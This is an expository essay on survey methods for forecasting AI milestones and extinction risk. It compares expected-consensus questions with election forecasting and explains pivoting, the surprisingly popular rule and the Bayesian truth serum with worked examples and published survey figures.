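| Preference | Whom will you vote for? | Should governments slow AI development? |
| Belief | Who will win? | Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? |
| Expected consensus | What share of respondents will say the Democrat will win? | What probability will the median expert give? |

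"Who will win?" asks for the respondent's own belief about an event, as does ESPAI's question on human extinction. An expected-consensus question about an election would ask people to predict how *other respondents* will answer "who will win?" None of the election studies above tested such a question. They compared beliefs with voting plans, and beliefs usually predicted the winner more accurately. The results therefore support asking experts what they believe, but give no reason to think that predictions of colleagues' beliefs would be better.

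The difference between predicting an event and predicting what other people think is easy to miss in elections, because the event consists of what other people do. Someone who predicts the winner has to think about other voters, much as an expert predicting the consensus has to think about colleagues. Predicting extinction from AI is a separate task from predicting what colleagues think about it, because whether AI systems escape human control depends on how the systems work and how people handle them.

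A voter who asks 21 friends how they will vote is sampling the votes that will decide the election, and if she could ask everyone, she would know the result. Suppose Ruth instead asks 21 colleagues whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Even if she could ask every AI researcher in the world, she would learn only what they believe, and they could all be wrong.

In a two-person race, more than half of voters support the candidate who gets the most votes, so a majority of friends is a better guide than one voter. Nothing guarantees that more than half of AI experts are right about a question. If each expert independently has a 45% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, the majority among 21 will be right only 32% of the time, and that chance falls as more experts are asked. A majority of friends can also mislead when the outcome of an election isn't a simple count of votes, as in 2016,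 when more voters chose Clinton but Trump won.

Ruth's colleagues may still know things that she doesn't, but her own estimate of 20% already takes account of anything they have told her, just as a voter's expectation takes account of what she knows about her friends. In making that estimate, she can give more weight to a colleague who has run the relevant experiments than to one who has read a headline. If the organizers ask only what the median colleague will say, she has to leave out her judgment of whose views deserve more weight.

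Comparing expectations with preferences is also less useful for extinction than for elections. Voting intentions are a sample of the votes that will decide the result, and they correctly predicted the winner in 69% of state races. Hardly anyone wants humanity to go extinct, so counting the experts who do would not help forecasters estimate the risk, and no study is needed to show that a belief question is better.

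### What feedback makes possible

Election forecasters can correct survey answers because they can compare past surveys with election results. PollyVote's equation is based on 217 surveys and the elections that followed, and it has been updated with the 2016 and 2020 results. Without those results, nobody would know whether to predict a landslide or a close race when 60% of people expect a candidate to win.

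Past election results can even be used to correct for an unrepresentative sample. Rothschild and Wolfers made forecasts using only the expectations of people who planned to vote Republican. These respondents were too optimistic about their party, so Rothschild and Wolfers used past elections to estimate the bias and correct for it. The corrected forecasts missed by an average of 4.8 percentage points, compared with 5.4 for forecasts based on the voting intentions of Republicans and Democrats together. Corrected forecasts using only Democrats' expectations were almost as accurate.

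AI surveys have unrepresentative samples too, but nobody can correct experts' estimates of extinction risk in the same way. If employees of AI companies put the risk at 2% and academics at 10%, the organizers can't check which group has usually been too optimistic, because extinction has never happened. They can measure each group's bias in forecasting benchmark scores or revenue, but XPT found almost no relationship between accuracy on near-term questions and estimates of long-run risk.

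Even regular feedback doesn't identify the best method for the next election. Graefe and colleagues compared six methods and found that the prediction market was the second most accurate from 1992 to 2012, with an average error of 1.3 points, but the least accurate in 2016. Across all six, methods that had done better in earlier elections tended to do slightly worse in 2016. Graefe and colleagues therefore recommend averaging several methods. *The PollyVote Forecast for the 2024 US Presidential Election* (Graefe, 2024) used this approach but wrongly predicted a narrow victory for Harris, with 50.8% of the two-party vote.

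### Where the comparison with elections works

The comparison with election forecasting works better when people's decisions settle the outcome and respondents know something about those people. In a referendum on limiting AI data centers, for example, forecasters could ask voters which side will win, or how their friends will vote, and check the answers against the count.

Whether a legislature will pass an AI law is a similar question. Suppose a bill would require companies to test their models for dangerous abilities. A survey of researchers might find that 70% support it, but only legislators can vote on it. Congressional staff and lobbyists may know which members are wavering, and asking them whether the bill will pass lets them use that knowledge.

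For the same reason, a survey about the bill needs people with different contacts. Thirty people who each know a different senator's office could be far better informed than three hundred researchers who have read the same article about Congress and will mostly repeat it. If the president is likely to veto the bill, one person who knows the president's intentions might be more informative than all of them.

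Experts can also suitably be asked what their panel will conclude, because their own answers make up the result. The expected-consensus question corresponds to "who will win?" only in this case. It works best when the vote is near. A panelist could learn how colleagues would vote today on whether AGI exists, but a vote in 2030 will also depend on what AI systems can do by then.

Researchers often misjudge the views of their whole field, but they may know their close colleagues' views better. The organizers of ESPAI could add a social-circle question, such as how many of the ten researchers a respondent works with most would put the risk of extinction above 10%. The answers might provide some information about the 85% who didn't answer the survey. They would also have the faults that Gelman found in polls about friends, because researchers who talk most about risk, or who have many collaborators,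 would have too much influence. The organizers could test for this by also asking respondents about a view that the organizers can check, such as how many of those ten colleagues signed a public letter.

Questions about other people might also help researchers study conduct that companies would rather not admit. The economist Peter Dorman told Gelman about a study of child labor in which he expected employers to hide what they paid children. He therefore asked them both what they paid and what they thought other employers paid, and the two sets of answers agreed closely. AI companies that are reluctant to say how often they shorten safety tests before a release might be willing to estimate it for their competitors. If the two sets of answers disagreed, researchers would need test records to find out whether companies were hiding their own conduct or misjudging their competitors'.

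## Methods that combine experts' own answers with their predictions of others

AI researchers have mostly read the same papers, so averaging their survey answers counts the shared evidence repeatedly. Organizers can partly correct for this by asking each expert both what she believes and what she thinks her colleagues will say on average. Her prediction depends more on shared evidence than her own answer does. The difference between the average answer and the average prediction therefore shows whether the experts' private evidence supports a higher or lower estimate.

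### Recovering the right date from two wrong averages

Suppose an AI milestone is 20 years away. Every expert has read the same report, with an estimate of 10 years. Each has also run her own experiments, and the results vary between experts but center on the true value of 20. The report and one expert's experiments are equally precise, and nobody has any other reason to favor one date over another (a *flat prior*).

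An expert with two equally precise sources should give them equal weight. If Ruth's experiments suggest 24 years, her answer is (10 + 24) / 2 = 17 years. If a colleague's experiments suggest 16 years, the colleague's answer is 13 years. In a large group, the experimental results average 20 years, so the experts' own answers average (10 + 20) / 2 = 15 years.

To predict her colleagues' average, Ruth reasons that they also combined the report with their own results. She hasn't seen those results, but she expects them to center on the truth, which she estimates at 17. She therefore predicts (10 + 17) / 2 = 13.5. The colleague who answered 13 predicts (10 + 13) / 2 = 11.5. The group's predictions average (10 + 15) / 2 = 12.5.

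Organizers would be wrong by 5 years if they asked only for experts' beliefs and by 7.5 years if they asked only about the consensus. The second error is larger because the report has half the weight in the experts' own answers and three-quarters of the weight in their predictions of others' answers.

But the two errors are related. The average belief is halfway between the report and the truth, and the average prediction is halfway between the report and the average belief. The gap between the averages, 2.5 years, is therefore half the distance from 15 to the truth. Adding the gap twice gives

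15 + 2 × (15 − 12.5) = 3 × 15 − 2 × 12.5 = 20.

With 100 experts, someone who could see the report and all the experiments would count each of the 101 sources once and estimate (10 + 100 × 20) / 101 = 19.9 years.

The multiple of two is right only because the sources are equally precise. Let *s* be the shared evidence, *t* the truth and *w* the weight that experts give their private evidence. Then the average belief is *f* = (1 − *w*)*s* + *wt*, and the average prediction is *g* = (1 − *w*)*s* + *wf*. Subtracting gives *f* − *g* = *w*(*t* − *f*), so

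*t* = *f* + (*f* − *g*) / *w*.

The table shows what happens when organizers add the gap twice regardless of *w*.

| Weight on private evidence | Average belief | Average prediction | Result of adding the gap twice | Correct multiple of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12 | 10.4 | 15.2 | 5 |
| 50% | 15 | 12.5 | 20 | 2 |
| 80% | 18 | 16.4 | 21.2 | 1.25 |

The gap is 1.6 years in both the first and last rows, but the organizers need to add 8 years in one case and 2 in the other, so they can't choose the right multiple from the gap alone.

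In theory, researchers could estimate the weight *w* from individual answers. If Ruth's own answer is a year later than a colleague's, her prediction of others' answers should be *w* years later than his. But people also tend to assume that others think as they do, which would make the estimate of *w* too large and the correction too small.

The method also can't correct an error shared by all the private evidence. If everyone's experiments centered on 16 years instead of 20, the average belief would be 13 and the average prediction 11.5, and adding twice the gap to the average belief would give 16. AI experts might have this problem if, for example, they all ran similar experiments on the same models.

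### Tests of pivoting

Palley and Soll, in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared* (2019), call this kind of correction *pivoting*. They also propose a cautious version, the minimal pivot, which adds the gap only once and would give 17.5 years in the example. In one set of experiments, people estimated how often biased coins would land on heads. Everyone saw the same sample of flips, and some saw extra flips. In another, 49 people estimated the prices of groceries in pictures.

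In *Neutral Pivoting*, Rilling (2024) argues for adding the gap (the average answer minus the average prediction) to the average answer twice. Under the model's assumptions, this is the largest fixed correction whose expected squared error in a large crowd never exceeds the plain average's. The correct multiple is larger if only some experts have private evidence. It would be four if half of them had it and all sources were equally precise.

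Rilling tested several methods on data from Palley and Soll and other researchers. One method, knowledge weighting, comes from Palley and Satopää's *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem* (2023). It uses people's predictions of their peers' answers to decide how much weight to give each person's own answer. The table gives root mean squared errors, so lower is better. The units differ between rows.

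| Task | Plain average | Gap added once | Knowledge weighting | Gap added twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, everyone has different extra flips | 7.53 | 5.34 | 5.28 | 5.29 |
| Coins, some people have different extra flips | 12.77 | 10.74 | 10.03 | 9.36 |
| Coins, some people share the same extra flips | 9.30 | 8.53 | 8.67 | 8.54 |
| Grocery prices | 8.90 | 8.32 | 8.17 | 7.79 |
| Calories in pictured food | 419 | 399 | 394 | 382 |
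| College basketball, round of 64 | 0.434 | 0.431 | 0.430 | 0.431 |

Adding the gap twice beat the plain average in all 12 of Rilling's data sets, including several of trivia questions. It reduced the error by 30% in the first coin task and by about 12% for groceries. But the task closest to forecasting AI was predicting basketball games, the only real events that people had to forecast, and there the error fell by less than 1% in the round of 64 and by 3% in the round of 16. These gains may have been small because sports fans had little private evidence about the games.

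Rilling also used the known answers to calculate the best multiple, which was 1.5 for the first coin task and 7.8 for groceries. A forecaster who applied the coin multiple to groceries would have corrected the price estimates far too little. For AI timelines, there are no known answers to calculate the multiple from.

Pivoting needs a reasonably large group. Adding the gap twice triples any error in the average belief and doubles any error in the average prediction, though these errors may partly cancel. Rilling found that pivoting did badly in groups of about five.

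### Surprisingly popular answers

For questions with a few possible answers, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed choosing the *surprisingly popular* answer, which is the one that gets more votes than people predicted. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, because they knew Philadelphia is a large city in the state. The minority who said no probably knew the capital is Harrisburg.

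People who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree with them, while people who said no expected to be outnumbered. The average predicted share of "yes" votes was therefore higher than the actual share. This made the correct answer, "no", the surprisingly popular one.

Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 90% would say yes if it were and 60% if it were not. If people know these figures but not which case is real, their predictions of the yes vote will fall between 60% and 90%. The actual vote will then be above the average prediction if Philadelphia is the capital and below it if it is not. A majority says yes in both cases, so the majority answer doesn't show which is real.

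Asking people how confident they are doesn't always show whether the majority is right. Prelec and colleagues describe two imaginary questions on which two-thirds of people vote yes, with yes voters 67% sure and no voters 83% sure on both. The right answer to one is no, because about 95% would have voted yes if yes were correct. The right answer to the other is yes, because only 17% would have voted yes if no were correct. A survey of AI experts that collected only votes and confidence could face the same ambiguity, even if everyone answered honestly.

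Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items and found that it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It made 48% fewer errors on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge questions. For most of these general knowledge questions, the average prediction was between 40% and 60%, so the rule was unlikely to overturn a majority.

They also asked 20 art professionals to guess the prices of modern artworks. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of recognizing that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the group did so only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that most art is cheap and allowed for it, so a majority vote counted the same fact 20 times. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed to judge a work expensive from 50% to about 25%. Experts who all know that global catastrophes are rare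 might make a similar collective error about AI, but researchers can't yet check those experts' answers as they could check the artworks' prices.

The rule can't correct for misleading evidence. For forecasts, Prelec and colleagues suggest asking what is more likely "given current evidence", because their method can't establish more than that.

Later work has not settled how well the rule performs outside such tests. *SP-Rank* (2026) notes that earlier studies used simulations or small groups, and offers a larger data set for comparing methods. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) applies the rule to answers from language models instead of people, where it does worse than a majority vote. The predictions in that paper are calculated probabilities of one model's answer given another's, so the result is limited evidence about human experts, though it does show that the rule's performance depends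 on where the predictions come from.

### What the rule selects for the scaling statement

In the NLP Community Metasurvey, 17% of researchers agreed that scaling could solve practically any important problem in their field, while respondents predicted on average that 47% would. "Disagree" therefore got 83% of the votes, compared with a predicted 53%. The surprisingly popular rule and a majority vote both select "disagree".

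The 30-point gap would be extra evidence against the statement only if researchers' opinions depended on evidence about what scaling can do, so that more of them would agree if the statement were true. They would also need a rough idea of how many would agree if it were true and how many if it were false. For example, they might expect 70% to agree if it is true and 17% if it is false. An average prediction of 47% would then reflect real uncertainty about scaling, and the low share who agreed would suggest that the statement is false.

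But if the 47% came from loud enthusiasts on Twitter or from guesses near the middle, the gap isn't evidence about scaling, and the Metasurvey can't distinguish between these explanations. The statement remains unresolved because successful models have used new techniques as well as scaling.

When people's predictions are near 50%, the rule will usually repeat the majority's answer. It overturns the majority on whether governments should regulate NLP systems, because 41% agreed and the average prediction was 35%. But that statement expresses a preference, so there is no fact for the rule to recover. On whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war, 36% agreed and the average prediction was 37%. The rule selects "disagree", but a one-point gap is too small to support any conclusion.

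The statement about the most-cited NLP systems of 2030 can at least be checked eventually. However, the surprisingly popular method and a majority vote both give "agree", so the outcome won't show which method is better.

### Rewarding honest answers with the Bayesian truth serum

The surprisingly popular rule grew out of a method for paying people to be honest when nobody can check their answers. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) describes this method, which removes the bias toward the consensus by rewarding answers that are more common than people predicted. Reciprocal scoring can create this bias because, as Karger and colleagues acknowledge, forecasters may earn more by leaving out evidence that others lack.

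Each respondent chooses an answer and predicts what share of people will choose each one. If she chooses answer *k*, her score is

ln(*x*ₖ / *y*ₖ) + Σ *x*ⱼ ln(*p*ⱼ / *x*ⱼ),

where *x* is the actual share choosing an answer, *y* is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for it, and *p* is her own prediction. The first part is positive if her answer is more common than predicted. The second part adds up over all the answers and penalizes inaccurate predictions. It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

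Suppose the question is whether the risk of extinction from AI is above 10%, and Ruth thinks it is. Everyone agrees that either 40% or 10% of researchers share this view, and that the two cases are equally likely. Ruth's own opinion is evidence for the first case, because she is four times as likely to hold it in that case as in the second. She therefore gives the first case an 80% chance and predicts that 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34% of researchers will say yes. By the same reasoning, a researcher who disagrees with Ruth gives the first case a 40% chance and predicts 22%.

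Ruth expects to be in the minority, but she expects her colleagues to underestimate its size. If 34% say yes and predict 34%, while the rest predict 22%, the average prediction is only about 26%. If everyone else is honest, the first part of her score will average 0.17 for saying yes and −0.12 for saying no. A colleague who thinks the risk is lower expects −0.33 for saying yes and 0.02 for saying no, so both expect to do better by answering honestly.

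The reward for honesty depends on people having different information about what others think. According to *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses the truth serum to train language models, Prelec recognized that the advantage of honesty shrinks toward zero when public information already shows how common each answer is. Well-known surveys like ESPAI could have this effect. The advantage also shrinks when people give the same answer for different reasons. Two researchers might both put the risk above 10%, one because they fear terrorists and the other because they fear losing control of AI, so neither could infer much about the other from their own answer.

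In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2024) reviewed more than 25 methods of this kind and concluded that nobody should yet use them in science, policy or business, because the evidence that they work is sparse and weak. The main problem is that the methods are complex. If respondents don't understand how their answers affect their pay, the payment formula gives them no reason to change those answers.

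Most experiments avoid the complexity by telling people that honesty will maximize their reward, without explaining why. This can work well. In a 2013 study by Weaver and Prelec, people said they would give 77% of their earnings to a hypothetical donation, while those told that honesty would maximize their reward said 47%. When the donation was real, people gave 44%. In a 2010 study by Barrage and Lee, 81% voted for a hypothetical donation, 66% after the statement about honesty, and 40% when the donation was real.

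These experiments mostly show the effect of the researchers' assurance that honest answers score highest, which is true only if others are honest and the theory's assumptions hold. Another Weaver and Prelec experiment provides better evidence. Its participants received no assurance but saw their scores after each question, and they gradually claimed to recognize fewer made-up names.

People can also learn to exploit such rewards. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment on a related method. Participants played repeatedly and soon coordinated on false answers that paid more. A comparison group that received a fixed fee answered more truthfully.

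### What happens with data from AI surveys

No survey of AI timelines or risk appears to have published a forecast corrected by any of these methods. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes reciprocal scoring, which doesn't correct for shared evidence. XPT collected both participants' own answers and their predictions of others' answers, so its organizers could try pivoting on that data.

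The closest case with published figures is *Futures with Digital Minds*, a 2025 survey by Caviola and Saad. They asked experts how likely it is that computer systems with subjective experience will exist by 2040, and what they expected their own group's median answer to be. Caviola and Saad did not pivot the results, but the calculation is simple.

| Group | People | Median belief | Average guess of the median | Result of adding the gap twice |
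|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy | 18 | 50% | 32% | 86% |
| Digital minds research | 18 | 50.5% | 42% | 67.5% |
| Philosophy and other sciences | 20 | 35% | 33.2% | 38.6% |
| Professional forecasting | 7 | 15% | 30.4% | −15.8% |

Pivoting strictly requires average beliefs rather than medians, and seven forecasters are too few. Even so, the correction moves the groups much further apart, and one of the results is impossible.

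The AI specialists' 18-point gap would justify an upward correction if each specialist had independent evidence that such systems are coming soon. Caviola and Saad mention this possibility, but they also suggest that professional pressure may keep people from discussing early dates. The survey may also have attracted people who expect early dates, and participants may not have allowed for this. The gap would not be evidence about 2040 under either of these last two explanations.

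Skill at predicting peers' answers may not identify the best-informed experts. Caviola and Saad tested about 50 correlations between this skill and participants' other answers, and none was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. They warn that the skill may only reflect knowing who took part.

The answer format can matter even more. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, AI researchers who answered in percentages gave 25% for 2034 and predicted that their colleagues would give 50%. Adding the gap (own answer minus prediction) twice turns their forecast into −25%. Those who answered in years gave 2050 both as their own forecast and as their prediction of their colleagues' forecast, so the same method would leave their forecast unchanged.

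### Averages, discussions and prediction markets

| Method | What each expert has to do | A way to manipulate the result | Does it need a known outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Give an estimate | Exaggerate the estimate | No |
| Group discussion | Share evidence, argue and revise | Hide evidence or dominate the group | No |
| Prediction market | Trade as new evidence arrives | Trade to move the price, at the risk of a loss | Yes |
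| Bayesian truth serum | Choose an answer and predict the vote | Agree on answers in advance | No |
| Surprisingly popular answer | Choose an answer and predict the vote | Predict too few votes for a favored answer | No |
| Pivoting | Give an estimate and predict the average | Exaggerate the estimate and shift the prediction the other way | No |

Asking people to predict others' answers adds little work when the subject is simple. In the general knowledge study by Prelec and colleagues, people took an average of 17 seconds to answer, state their confidence and predict how others would vote. Predicting colleagues' views on AI takes more thought, and the truth serum becomes cumbersome when the answers are probabilities. A related method, the Bayesian market, accepts only yes-or-no answers. Lehmann notes that using it to measure beliefs about an AI crisis could take 100 questions, each asking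 whether the probability is at least a different percentage.

Pivoting makes manipulation easier. In a survey of 100 people, a respondent who raises her own estimate from 50% to 100% raises the plain average by half a percentage point. If the organizers add the gap twice, the same change raises the result by 1.5 points, and she can add another point by lowering her prediction of others from 50% to 0%. Prelec and colleagues recommend using the truth serum to discourage dishonest predictions, but someone who wants to influence AI policy may care more about the published number than about a small bonus.

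Unlike a formula for combining answers, discussion lets experts explain their private evidence. But Tausczik and Boons, in *Distributed Knowledge in Crowds*, describe a large body of research showing that groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows. Davis-Stober (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, cites evidence that people's errors become more alike when they see one another's predictions, which can make the group less accurate. In an experiment described in *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026), groups whose members started with a stronger shared bias did worse, partly because the bias made members pay more attention to one another.

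Good organization can overcome these problems. Atanasov (2017), in *Distilling the wisdom of crowds*, reports a large experiment in which prediction markets were more accurate than a simple average of individual forecasts. Teams that discussed their forecasts did better than the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and adjusted for over- or underconfidence. The teams' advantage was greatest early in long-running questions. However, these adjustments require questions with known answers, and Sarma and colleagues note that AGI forecasting lacks them.

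Rilling's comparison didn't include discussion or markets, so there is no good basis for ranking pivoting against them. An organizer such as LEAP could test this fairly by asking panelists for their own forecasts and their predictions of others' forecasts on AI milestones due within a year, then comparing the pivoted forecasts with those from team discussions and markets on the same milestones.

### Distant and unlikely events

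Prediction markets are a poor tool for estimating extinction risk. A trader who correctly bet on extinction could never collect, so the contract would be nearly worthless however high the risk. Long delays also depress prices. At 5% interest, $1 payable in 2100 is worth less than 3 cents in 2026, so unless the market pays interest, even a trader certain of winning should pay no more than that. The surprisingly popular rule avoids both problems because, as the blog post *Surprising Popularity* points out, its organizers never need to learn the true answer.

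*Choice-matching*, another method in Lehmann's review, links an uncheckable question to a checkable one. Organizers could ask whether the risk of extinction is above 10%, along with forecasts of AI milestones due by 2030. Ruth's reward would depend partly on the accuracy of her own milestone forecasts and partly on the accuracy of those made by people who gave the same answer about extinction. If she expects people who share her view of the risk to forecast the milestones best, she should state that view honestly.

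People may not see the connection that a survey's organizers see between two paired questions. When researchers in Warsaw used choice-matching to pair a question about solar panels with one about reforestation, only 54% of people in a follow-up survey thought that support for one went with support for the other, and 25% thought the opposite. Similarly, experts who make the same forecasts for 2030 can disagree about the risk of extinction.

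Pivoting is awkward for small probabilities. If experts' average belief is 5% and their average prediction is 3%, adding twice the gap to the average belief gives 9%. If the average belief is 3% and the average prediction is 5%, the result is −1%, which Rilling's procedure would raise to zero. An error of two percentage points in either average could therefore determine whether the estimated risk is alarming or zero. In their coin experiments, Palley and Soll found that the minimal pivot helped least when the true probability was close to 0% or 100%, because both beliefs and predictions tended toward 50%.

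*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* argues that plain averages of probabilities are underconfident, and that counting shared evidence too often does not fully explain their errors. Suppose three experts start with a 1% estimate of a risk, and each finds evidence that raises their own estimate to 5%. The average is 5%, which is right if they all found the same evidence. If each found independent evidence, the right combined estimate is about 59%, because each piece multiplies the odds by about 5.2.

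Experts' predictions of their colleagues' answers could in principle show which case holds. Experts who know that their evidence is shared would predict 5%, while those whose evidence is private would predict little more than 1%. This would work only if experts could judge their colleagues' estimates to within a few percentage points and based their answers on evidence rather than habit or reputation.
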